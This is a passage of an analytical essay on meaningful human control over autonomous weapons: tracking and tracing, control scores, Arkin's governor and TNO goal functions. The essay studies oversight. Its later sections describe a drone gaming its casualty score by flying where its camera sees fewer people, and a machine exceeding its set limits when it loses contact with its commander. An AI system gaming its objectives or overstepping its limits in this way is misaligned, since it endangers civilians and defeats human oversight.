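In the standard illustration, a drunk driver cannot control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a decision made the day before may make a commander responsible for a missile that nobody can recall. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject Asaro's demand that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they also reject Roorda's view that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list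 of what a general would have to judge before launching an autonomous drone, including whether the drone can obey the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained.

The account leaves open how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski asks whether someone needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. Hardly any commander could meet the expert standard for a weapon based on machine learning, whereas a few demonstrations might be enough to learn its typical behaviour. For an attack, it is probably most useful to know where the weapon tends to fail.

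Naming a culprit afterwards does not satisfy the tracing condition. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski argues that designating the driver as responsible would not have been enough for tracing, because the driver also needed suitable training and a practical chance to act. Verdiesen's oversight framework addresses the separate question of whether such a person then has to answer to anyone.

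### Meeting one condition without the other

A landmine can satisfy tracing but fail tracking. The officer who lays it knows that it will explode whoever steps on it, and that people will blame her if it kills a child. If a ceasefire begins the next morning, she no longer has a reason to kill anyone, but the mine will still explode if someone steps on it.

The reverse case is harder to notice. Suppose a targeting program picks only lawful targets and adjusts correctly when the facts or orders change. Its programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the program because they have had too little training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this division of knowledge and responsibility and conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The program might work well for months, but if the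 enemy changed its vehicles and the program began to make mistakes, the commanders would not know what to look for.

A system can also meet both conditions when it is used to commit a crime. In another example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. They count this as meaningful human control and accept that it makes her clearly culpable without making the attack any better.

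### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons by how closely they influence a machine's behaviour. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* applies their idea to devices that turn brain signals into speech. It gives the example of a driver who steers to overtake and overtakes to get home. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* lists four kinds of reason: intentions, plans, norms and values. Intentions are closest to the behaviour and usually the simplest, while values are the most distant.

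Suppose a drone's list of 100 barracks includes ten buildings that are actually apartment houses. The operator intends to destroy the building at a given address, and the commander plans to deprive the enemy of barracks. The relevant norm is distinction, which rests on the value that war should spare people who take no part in it. If the address belongs to an apartment house, a direct hit carries out the operator's intention but does not follow the commander's plan, the norm or the value.

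The order also helps to separate the three kinds of failure. In a performance failure, the system does not follow even the near reason. In a specification failure, it does not follow the plan. In a norm failure, the plan itself conflicts with more distant norms or values.

Kozlovski quotes a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested for cars. The system should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy asks to drive her automated car herself, and the car hands over control. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, it takes control back, because safety is the more distant reason.

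This rule could be dangerous in war. Suppose an operator sees a child on her screen and presses "abort". Her intention is a near reason, and the commander's plan to destroy a rocket launcher is a more distant one. If the software has not detected the child, it will follow the rule by ignoring the operator and carrying out the plan. The norm of distinction is an even more distant reason, and it favours aborting, but the software cannot apply it to a child it has not detected. An order to abort therefore needs priority regardless of the ranking.

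### A patrol drone, step by step

A hypothetical armed drone patrols a supply road through farmland at night. Its operators have set it to attack anyone who stops at the roadside and digs, because that is how the enemy plants bombs. Before using it, the army runs its software on recordings of 40 people digging there. The software marks all 40 as targets, although only four were planting bombs and the other 36 were farmers clearing irrigation ditches.

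1. **List the reasons.** The operators intend to attack people who dig. The commander plans to keep bombs off the road. The law allows attacks on the bombers and forbids attacks on the farmers. The wider purpose of the operation is to protect the people who live in the valley.
2. **Change the facts.** Replace a bomber with a farmer and leave everything else alone. The drone should now hold its fire, but in all 36 recordings of farmers its software still marks a target. It tracks the operators' intention and misses every reason behind it.
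3. **Change the reasons.** The commander agrees to a truce from midnight. The drone is working from orders loaded at dusk and will attack until dawn, so it does not reliably track her plans either.
4. **Look for the person.** The engineer knows that the software detects only digging, but thinks its use is the army's business. The commander accepts responsibility, but believes that the drone recognises bombs. The operator has learned to fly it and has never seen the test results. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so tracing fails.
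5. **Repair it and test again.** Someone shows the commander the 40 recordings, and tracing now holds. If she launches the drone anyway, the farmers are in as much danger as before. To improve tracking, she could have the drone report people who dig to a foot patrol, and require it to check for new orders before it does anything else.

A performance report on the original drone would have been excellent, since it found every person who dug.

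### Four properties for designers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work on. The paper's examples are self-driving cars and automated hiring. The table applies the properties to the patrol drone instead.

| Property | What it requires | For the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | People define where the system can work and where it ought to, and it stays within those limits | It may attack only along stretches of road without farmland |
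| Compatible representations | People and software have matching pictures of the task, the setting and each other's limits | The screen reads "person digging", not "bomber" |
| Ability and authority | The people responsible are able to steer or stop the system, and allowed to | The operator has a clear picture, enough time and a working abort button |
| Links to human decisions | Investigators can follow each action back to the people who made it possible, and those people know they are responsible | The log names the officer who chose digging as the sign of an attack |

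The third property comes with the useful rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An operator who is allowed to abort an attack but has only two seconds and a blurred image to judge it by has authority without ability, and blaming her for a farmer's death would make her a scapegoat.

Moral limits are the hardest to build into a system. An engineer can keep a drone within a mapped area, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect its moral boundary to stay unclear, because people disagree about it and much of it cannot be measured. They leave decisions at that boundary to people, including the decision not to use the system at all.

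They derived the properties by brainstorming across several disciplines, not by testing systems. In their view, a system that completely lacks one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. They do not say how much of each is enough. They also call control "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI", because it does not stop people from knowingly designing or using a system for unethical ends, such as an army building a drone with all four properties to kill the farmers.

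### Attempts to measure control

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a general framework for safety-critical systems, based on a review of work in defence, driving and health care. The framework arranges the parts of a system and the people around it by their distance from the system's behaviour. Calvert criticises Kwik's earlier framework for autonomous weapons for concentrating on the operator when many other people influence the weapon. In driving, designers and regulators exert control from a distance by updating the system, which is close to recalibration, while drivers improve their control through training and experience. For the patrol drone, the framework would show who could change the rule about digging, but not whether any of them would notice that it needed changing.

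Researchers on automated driving have gone further towards measurement. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, express each person's reasons, such as obeying traffic rules, as mathematical functions and use them to score possible paths for the vehicle. Users can adjust the weights, and a balancing term discourages paths that ignore anyone completely. This resembles a goal function, a weighted formula that a system can use to choose between actions. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests whether models that interpret images and text respond systematically to explicit human reasons when making driving decisions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares how much control drivers feel they have with how they behave while overtaking in a simulator.

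The method in *CARE Drive* would suit weapons, since it resembles the second and third steps of the drone example. But traffic has published rules, and other drivers rarely try to deceive the car. Once the enemy learned what the patrol drone reacted to, bombers could stop digging at the roadside, and a test from last month would be weak evidence that the drone's behaviour still followed human reasons.

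In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose a single score for control, designed for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. Assessors score a system from 0 to 1 on each of five parts, multiply each score by its weight and add the results.

| Part | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented its behaviour before use | Its behaviour is documented across all conditions of use |
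| Predict | 0.25 | Its users cannot see how it selects targets | Its users can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | An operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible once visible | People have hours or more to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of its actions survives | A body outside the unit can review the log |

The pass mark rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian:

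pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Nayak and colleagues set R, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, at 15. For π = 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875. The researchers scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, and all failed, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91.

The weights have no empirical basis. Nayak and colleagues found no published survey of experts that ranks these five parts, and they call their numbers illustrative. They gave "override" the most weight because the European Union's AI Act and the ICRC both stress the ability to stop a system. The value of R is just as arbitrary, since no court has adopted it. All eleven operations still fail when the weights are changed within a wide range, so that finding is fairly solid. The imaginary system's pass is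 less solid, because three copies of a language model that scored the same cases from the written criteria gave it only 0.80 to 0.82. The copies agreed closely with one another, which suggests that the criteria are clear, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Adding up the parts also lets high scores on some parts make up for a low score on another. If π is 0.5, the pass mark falls to 0.63, and a weapon that nobody can stop still passes with 0.70 if it gets full marks on the other four parts. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and require a separate minimum for each part, which makes the total mostly redundant.

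A bigger problem is that the score does not measure tracking. Nayak and colleagues use "understand" and "predict" to represent tracking, but both describe what people know about the system, which belongs to tracing. The drone with 100 buildings on its list would get full marks for prediction even though the list includes apartment houses. A weapon with a perfect score of 1 would pass even when aimed at a hospital, where the pass mark is 0.98. This example supports their warning that passing does not certify a system as lawful.

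### Whose reasons count

To test whether a system tracks human reasons, someone must first list those reasons. Soldiers who drive a supply road at night may want a drone to attack anyone who digs nearby, while farmers want to dig there to water their fields. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that choosing the relevant people and reasons is a moral decision, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it.

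The law of war protects the farmers whether or not anyone in the army cares about them, so a test that left out their protection would be wrong. But the law does not specify exactly how much extra risk the soldiers should accept to spare them.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems should track only normative reasons, meaning good reasons for an act, and not people's actual motives. That would remove the awkward result about the criminal commander, because her wish for an unlawful advantage is not a good reason. But *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a drawback. Good reasons are facts, which are the same for everyone. A system that follows them does not show whose control it is under, so tracking can do little to identify who is responsible.

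Sometimes the reasons do not favour any single option. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who must respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Negotiation and punishment may both be defensible, and neither is clearly better. Software could give every reason a weight and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski thinks the precision would be false, because justice and deterrence have no common unit. The software could instead detect such cases and pass them to a person, but it would do so constantly if they are as common as Kozlovski believes.

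When more than one response is acceptable, a tester can fail a system only for a response that no acceptable weighing of the reasons would allow, such as attacking a farmer who is clearing a ditch. This kind of test can show that a system fails to track human reasons. Each new situation the system passes makes it more likely that it does track them, but the test cannot measure exactly how well.

### "Meaningful human command"

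In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command as the aim. By control they mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. This often requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows down machines that armies buy for their speed. They model their proposal on mission command, in which commanders in many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve, why and within what limits, and let them choose the method. A machine would receive the commander's intent in the same way, and could divide up the task and pass parts of it to other machines.

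Part of this disagreement is about words. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required constant supervision, and a machine that reliably acted on a commander's intent would satisfy their tracking condition.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional story. An unconscious soldier needs surgery, and a commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. She chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without her reply. When the message arrives, the commander approves and notes that the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve her wider intent.

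The vehicle has put a distant reason, saving the soldier's life, above a nearer one, the limit on detours. That is sensible in the story, since waiting could kill him. Suppose, though, that the patrol drone must ask before attacking anyone within 200 metres of a house. The link fails, and a man starts digging 150 metres from one. If the drone may relax its limit to keep the road clear, it can attack him without asking when nobody can check the decision.

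The argument also relies too heavily on the story, which is fiction. A 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker found that machines could only partly apply commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three ratings to "yes" based on their story and their reading of recent research. But they acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of its mission.

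Replacing control with command would also weaken tracing. Hepworth and colleagues aim to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than predict what it will do in every case. That makes it harder for anyone to understand its likely effects, especially once it delegates to other machines. They insist that the commander remains accountable, but they also place accountability with the military unit as a whole, whereas tracing requires an individual. A human subordinate can answer for exceeding her orders, but a machine cannot, so either the commander must answer for a choice she did not foresee and could not stop, or nobody is accountable for it.

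Armies could adopt part of the proposal without these losses. A commander can leave the route, speed and search pattern to the machine while keeping the limits on whom it may attack fixed, so that it holds its fire when it cannot contact her.

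## Writing ethical norms into a system and changing them later

Engineers can put a norm into a machine as a hard rule or as a weight. A hard rule forbids or requires something outright, such as "never fire within 200 metres of a hospital". A weight makes an outcome count for more or less, such as "subtract ten points for each expected civilian casualty". Either can prevent some unlawful attacks without capturing the whole of morality, which may be impossible. But people must be able to change a rule or weight when an attack shows that it was wrong.

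### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design based on hard rules is Arkin's ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. In a prototype that Arkin and two colleagues built for a simulated drone, it works as follows:

1. Sensors and intelligence supply simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
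2. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and apply to every mission, while others come from the rules of engagement for this one. Breaking a single prohibition blocks the attack.
3. The governor looks for an order that requires the attack. If there is none, the drone holds its fire even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
4. The governor searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. If every combination does too much harm for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

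In one simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, and allows the attack even though it may kill the people in the taxi.

Rules like these are easy to inspect because an officer can see which prohibition blocked an attack. The officer can also switch a mission rule on or off without changing the others, but changing a rule that comes from the law of war requires two-key permission.

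However, no prohibition settled what should happen to the people in the taxi, so the governor used a table that matches the importance of a target, from 1 to 5, with the civilian harm it can justify. A target of importance 1 justifies none, importance 2 justifies "low" harm, and importance 5 justifies "high" harm. Such a table is a coarse set of weights. Arkin's team invented its values for the demonstration, and a governor in actual use would need real ones. The design also assumes that the drone can tell soldiers from civilians and accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

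The governor was one of four parts in Arkin's plan, according to the summary of his 2007 report quoted in *robot ethics* by the arts and research network FoAM. The others were ethical limits on the robot's behaviour from the start, a mechanism for advising operators about who is responsible, and emotion-like functions that would let the machine help correct itself by adapting after it has acted unethically.

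### TNO's goal functions

Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO describe a different approach in the military journal *Militaire Spectator*. They acknowledge that coded rules of engagement are transparent and that breaches are usually obvious. But they argue that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that when two rules conflict, only a trade-off can resolve the conflict. Arkin's governor resolves such conflicts in favor of the prohibition. That is a sensible default, but it does not always protect more civilians. If a rocket launcher beside a school is about to shell a town, holding fire protects the school but may leave the town to be hit.

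TNO's alternative is a goal function, which gives each goal a weight and scores the possible outcomes. A self-driving car might weigh travel time, comfort, pollution and road safety, and choose a different route when traffic changes. For a weapon, Elands and colleagues want the function to produce the decisions that qualified people would make if they had enough time and information. They divide the work between several parties:

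1. Lawmakers write an ethical goal function that includes the laws of war and applies, as far as possible, to every operation.
2. The government and military leaders set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a mission.
3. The commander writes a mission goal function, with a weight for each goal. It must comply with the ethical goals and the rules of engagement.
4. The system estimates the current situation, predicts the results of each possible course of action, and selects the one with the best score.
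5. The system explains its choice to the commander, who approves or vetoes it. She can also ask beforehand what it would do in hypothetical situations.
6. Courts judge any unlawful conduct, and lawmakers keep updating the ethical function as society and technology change. TNO calls this updating a "socio-technological feedback loop".

A goal function is useful in practice because it forces planners to work out how each action serves the mission. According to Elands and colleagues, armed forces often measure effort, such as the number of flights or bombs dropped, because nobody has done this. A goal function also keeps goals separate from the software that works out how to reach them. In older systems, the manufacturer's programmers often wrote the goals into the code, where lawmakers could not see them or easily change them.

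The system is never allowed to change its own goal function. Elands and colleagues suggest that blockchain, a type of record that is hard to alter secretly, could help keep malicious outsiders from changing it. They also consider adding hard-coded rules of engagement as a "red line", accepting that the system will then sometimes miss the best-scoring action.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone finds an enemy rocket launcher parked beside a house. It can strike now, or wait for the launcher to drive into open country. Striking now has a 0.9 chance of success and 0.4 expected civilian casualties, which means that ten such strikes would harm four civilians on average. Waiting has only a 0.6 chance of success, because the launcher may escape, but expected casualties fall to 0.05. Success is worth 10 points, and each expected casualty costs a penalty of p points:

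Strike now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × p = 9 − 0.4p

Wait: 0.6 × 10 − 0.05 × p = 6 − 0.05p

At a penalty of 5, striking scores higher than waiting, 7 to 5.75. At a penalty of 10, waiting scores higher, 5.5 to 5. The scores are equal when 0.35p = 3, where p is the penalty, so the choice changes at a penalty of about 8.6.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists an objection to such calculations, that an ethical system should not put numbers on human life. But a commander who strikes here acts as if the penalty were below 8.6, even if she has never thought of a number. Writing the penalty down lets other people challenge it. The objection still has some force, because the same commander might refuse a similar strike elsewhere for reasons that no single penalty captures.

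Only the ratio between the penalty and the value of success affects the choice. Suppose lawmakers fix the penalty at 10, but the commander doubles the value of success to 20. Striking then scores higher, 14 to 11.5. Under TNO's division of work, a commander could therefore outweigh the lawmakers' penalty without changing it. Anyone checking that the mission function complies with the ethical one would have to look at both numbers together.

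Suppose a false record lists the house as abandoned, so the drone calculates zero expected casualties from striking. Striking then scores 9 at every penalty, because the drone multiplies the penalty by zero, while waiting scores at most 6. This is a specification failure, and reviewers would not fix its cause by raising the penalty in response to the deaths.

Lawmakers could add a hard limit that forbids any action with more than 0.2 expected civilian casualties. The drone would then compare the scores of only the actions that pass. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes a similar order of reasoning, in which an action must produce at least as much benefit as any other ethical action available. The table shows what the drone would do.

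| Setting | Record correct | Record falsely shows no one at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 5, no limit | Strikes | Strikes |
| Penalty 10, no limit | Waits | Strikes |
| Penalty 5, limit 0.2 | Waits | Strikes |
| Penalty 10, limit 0.2 | Waits | Strikes |

The limit makes up for a penalty that is too low, but not for a false record, since a strike wrongly recorded as having zero expected casualties passes any limit. The limit also ignores military advantage. It allows a strike with 0.19 expected casualties and forbids one with 0.21, whether the targeted launcher is out of ammunition or about to fire on a town. The legal rule of proportionality depends on military advantage, so a fixed limit can only supplement it.

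Treating doubt differently might help. Elands and colleagues mention that a system can average over the possible outcomes of an action or plan for the worst one. Suppose experience shows that one in four records of abandoned houses is wrong. If the drone averages, a strike carries 0.1 expected casualties, which is within the limit, and at a penalty of 10 it scores 8 and is chosen. If the drone plans for the worst case, the figure is 0.4 and the limit blocks the strike. But a drone that always assumed the worst would hardly ever fire, so someone has to decide which doubts it may ignore. In this example, that seemingly technical setting determines whether the drone attacks a house with people in it.

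The scores also look more exact than they are. With a penalty of 10 and a correct record, waiting scores half a point higher than striking. If the chance of success after waiting is instead 0.5, striking scores half a point higher, and few planners could say which estimate is right. A commander would learn more from seeing which small changes in the estimates would reverse the choice than from seeing "5.5 against 5". An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A figure of 0.4 could mean a 40 per cent chance of harming one person or a 1 per cent chance of harming forty.

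### Whose values set the weights

The example takes the penalty as given, but someone has to choose it. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, propose something close to a vote. Kester is also one of the TNO researchers behind the military framework. Their formula is

U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here s is the situation before an action, a is the action, and s′ is the situation afterwards. Each Cᵢ is a group of related, measurable factors, such as injuries. Person n gives each group a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses a curve f for how strongly the score responds to changes in that group. For example, one person might count the tenth injury the same as the first, while another might count it as worse. The formula adds up everyone's scores. Lawmakers can impose legal rules as separate constraints.

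The formula scores the action as well as the result because people's moral judgments depend on who did what to whom. People have to agree on which factors may count, how to combine the scores, and how to check afterwards whether the function works, but not on the weights. Aliman and Kester would repeat the process at regular intervals, like elections, because moral opinions change.

The method of combining scores can matter as much as the values people choose. Suppose three people set the penalty in the drone example at 5, 5 and 20. The average is 10, so the drone waits, although two of the three chose a penalty at which it would strike. If it used the median, 5, it would strike. Neither method is neutral, and people would have to choose one before they knew which side it favoured.

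Aliman and Kester's proposal is meant for AI in general and fits weapons less well. The civilians most at risk from a weapon usually live in another country, so they would have no say in the weights, though the legal constraints would still protect them. One check they suggest is whether society becomes more satisfied with the system over time, but a public could be quite satisfied with a weapon that harms only foreigners.

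Finding out which values people hold is part of value sensitive design, an approach in which engineers consider values before they build. Boshuijzen-van Burken examines its strengths and weaknesses to prepare for its use when armed forces design and buy autonomous systems. Verdiesen and Dignum tried the approach on a weapon in a small study, *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (2022). They invited 33 experts, of whom 14 joined one of two online panels. The participants came from the Dutch defence ministry, policy, industry, research and a non-governmental organisation, and 12 gave usable answers.

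The panels considered an armed drone protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. The drone detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The participants listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each option, ranked the options, discussed the values involved, and ranked the options again.

| Option | What the drone does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detects weapons aimed at the soldiers and warns them | 1 | 1 |
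| B | Detects the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| E | Identifies three armed people as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence, and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| C | Detects the weapons and attacks | 4 | 5 |
| D | Identifies the three people with 99% confidence and attacks | 5 | 4 |
| F | None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen and Dignum emphasise that C and D swapped places after the discussion, although most participants said they had not changed their rankings or had not meant to. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so chance could easily explain the swap. Both rankings placed every option that leaves the attack to people above the two that do not, which is more informative than the swap. Participants also ranked F last, so as a group they preferred even an automatic attack to rejecting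 all the options.

The discussion exposed a disagreement about reliability that a questionnaire alone would probably have missed. Military participants thought that "99 per cent confidence" made the drone more reliable, while an expert in computer vision thought that 99 per cent was too uncertain and that the figure made the system harder to understand. Even if they all gave reliability the same weight, they would still disagree about how reliable the drone was. Participants also had to point out that the researchers' list of 16 values left out distinction and precautions, two of the three main rules of war.

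Panels like these do not produce a goal function. Nayak and colleagues point out that the study shows which values experts consider important, but not how much each should weigh. Verdiesen and Dignum warn that non-experts might answer differently, and they do not expect discussion to settle the dispute between supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons.

Another group at TNO, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, has tried to make values more measurable. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, they tested their method on an app that advises people with a chronic lung disease. They broke values such as patient well-being down into measurable factors such as pain. Three people with health care experience, one of them also a patient, then ranked the factors on a game board and placed coloured chips on five-point scales to show when the app could recommend home care, medicine or a doctor.

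The participants agreed that if any single factor called for a doctor, the app should recommend one, however good the other factors looked. They also refused to let a shortage of medical staff count at all. A weighted sum could break these hard rules. Three people discussing a health app are weak evidence about weapons, but the result is a reason to ask whether people want weights before asking what the weights should be. Ziegfeld and colleagues say that they do not yet know how to turn such discussions into a mathematical model, or how to reconcile groups whose priorities conflict.

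### Changing the norms after use

*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), later work from TNO, divides the feedback loop into four nested loops. In the governance loop, lawmakers and others revise laws and principles. In the design loop, developers decide how people and machine will share the work. In the configuration loop, people build the system and set its limits for a mission, and in the operation loop they use it. Each outer loop sets bounds for the ones inside it, and experience in an inner loop can lead people to revise decisions made in an outer one.

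A team of lawyers, lawmakers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and non-governmental organisations assesses what unintended harm a particular system could do in a particular setting. The team then defines the goals and values, decides how to represent them, and tests the result, for example in simulations. Simple rules may be enough for the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch warships at close range. Complex, fast-moving situations may need a "harm model", an approximate mathematical version of the values. The team repeats the check periodically and may have to redo parts of the process for a new mission. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should.

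*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) follows one correction through an invented case. The drone from the panel study attacks three people after identifying them with 99 per cent confidence. A review after the attack finds that its confidence was 100 per cent for two of them but only 97 per cent for the third. The software had averaged the three figures, and nobody had specified that each identification had to reach 99 per cent. Auditors trace the problem to the technical requirement, the manufacturer changes the software, and a committee carries out a legal review before the drone returns to use.

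The correction is sensible, but it does not lower the expected number of mistakes the rule permits. If the confidence figures are accurate, the expected number of wrongly identified people in the original attack was 0.03, all of it from the third person. The corrected rule still permits an attack on three people identified at exactly 99 per cent each, which gives the same 0.03. The new rule is fairer because it prevents the drone from placing most of the risk on one person, but the ministry would need a higher threshold if it wanted fewer mistakes overall. Reviewers have to know whether they want fairness or fewer mistakes before they change the threshold.

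Changing a weight also affects decisions that nobody complained about. If reviewers raise the casualty penalty from 5 to 10 after a bad strike, the drone will reverse every two-way choice whose flip point lies between those numbers. To retest the system, engineers can calculate the flip points for a large collection of past and imagined situations, and give commanders and lawyers the situations in which the drone's decision would change. A new prohibition in Arkin's governor is easier to check, because it affects only the situations it describes.

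A system's behaviour can change even when its goal function is fixed. Suppose the drone learns from experience that houses near launchers are often empty, and halves its casualty estimates. At a penalty of 10, striking then scores 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 7, the same as with the old estimates and a penalty of 5, so the drone strikes where it used to wait. TNO's ban on machines changing their own goals therefore needs to be combined with retesting whenever the system updates its predictions.

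The framework also needs a plan for situations that the function does not cover. *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, an earlier TNO paper by Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, warned that autonomous machines could not yet handle failures and unexpected situations. In the 2023 paper, a human operator must take over when the function does not cover a situation. In its example, a United Nations commander is defending a compound against small drones carrying grenades while refugees approach from a nearby village. She shoots down only the drones that are not above the refugees, until she loses the video feed showing where the refugees are. She then switches the defences to automatic because they still receive the location data and are designed to spare drones above people.

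Then refugees report that rocket vehicles are gathering in the village. If the goal function does not cover this new threat, the commander has to take over again, even though she switched to automatic because she could no longer see. Someone also has to notice that the function no longer fits the situation, and the software may not detect a danger that its designers left out.

### Gaming the score

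A system can meet its goals as written in a way that nobody wanted, which researchers call perverse instantiation. Suppose the drone estimates casualties from the people its camera has detected. A flight path behind a ridge, where the camera sees fewer people, will then score better than a path with a clear view. The drone will choose the path behind the ridge because it selects the highest score, without any intention to cheat. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) argues that avoiding such results requires goal functions to include more about the context and about how people experience events. Extra information would help here if it included how much of the area the camera had searched. But each added factor needs a weight and creates more combinations to test.

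Planners can get around hard limits in a similar way. If the limit of 0.2 expected casualties applies to each strike, a planner can split an attack with 0.3 expected casualties into two strikes with 0.15 each. Both strikes pass, but civilians are no safer. A limit on the whole operation would close this loophole, but someone would then have to decide how to divide the allowance over the course of the operation.

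An enemy can also exploit the goal function. Aliman and Kester distinguish between fooling a system's perception and finding situations that its goal function scores wrongly. An enemy could fool the system's perception by making an occupied house look empty. The function could score a situation wrongly if it counted only people near the blast. Destroying a pumping station at night would then look harmless, even if it left a town without clean water the next day. An enemy who knew this could place a launcher beside the pumps.

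This complicates TNO's wish to publish the ethical goal function so that campaigners, allies and courts can examine it. An enemy could also use it to learn exactly how many civilians must be near a launcher to protect it from attack. Armed groups already hide among civilians without knowing any formula, so secrecy would not end the practice. Lawmakers could publish the goals, the method and the general limits, and let a parliamentary committee or court inspect the exact numbers in private. That would protect the numbers but somewhat limit public scrutiny.

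### Who has to justify an override

Under TNO's framework, a commander or operator may abort a mission if the system performs far below expectations or acts against its mission goal function. But Elands and colleagues say that someone who overrides a plan the machine has correctly derived from its goals will be held accountable for disregarding the limits set by lawmakers or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to judicial authorities.

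Without the rule, a commander could ignore the system's refusal and attack a house that the lawmakers' function protects. Elands and colleagues think moral pressure can lead commanders to make over-cautious decisions, and they also hope that settling dilemmas in advance will relieve that pressure.

But the exception for poor performance does not cover specification and norm failures, in which the machine follows its function correctly. These cases most need human judgment, yet the rule requires the person who intervenes to explain herself. An operator who suspects that the "abandoned" house is occupied has a few seconds to decide and perhaps a glimpse of laundry as evidence. If she stops the strike and the launcher escapes, everyone can see the result. If she was right about the house, the people inside survive, but there may be no evidence that they were in danger. If she lets the strike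 proceed, she can point to the function that lawmakers approved. An operator who already tends to trust the machine therefore has little reason to intervene.

Elands and colleagues say their framework's claimed benefits still need scientific validation, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it in a simulator by giving operators the same faulty plans with and without the duty to justify an override.

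The rule could also distinguish between kinds of override. A person who makes the system attack when its goal function would have it hold fire should have to justify the decision. Someone who stops an attack could just record what she saw, unless stopping it exposed others to immediate danger, as it would if the system were a gun shooting down incoming rockets. These records would help the feedback loop, because each one marks a situation in which a person's judgment differed from the goal function's output. If operators expect an inquiry every time they stop an attack, reviewers will see fewer of these differences and may conclude that the weights are right.

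## Limits, legal review and testing before use

An operator can stop an attack only while she can communicate with the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as things that can cut the link to a drone. Some drones fly without a link from the start. Without a link, only the inputs people made before launch remain relevant, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. People therefore have to make their judgments in advance, by limiting what the weapon may do, reviewing whether its use would be lawful, and testing how it behaves.

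### Limits on target, area, time and setting

Each limit on a weapon takes the place of a judgment that someone at the controls could otherwise have made at the last moment.

| Limit | Example | Judgment it replaces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attack only radar transmitters | Is this object military? | A civilian airport has a similar radar |
| Area | Search one square kilometre | Who else is nearby? | Civilians enter the area |
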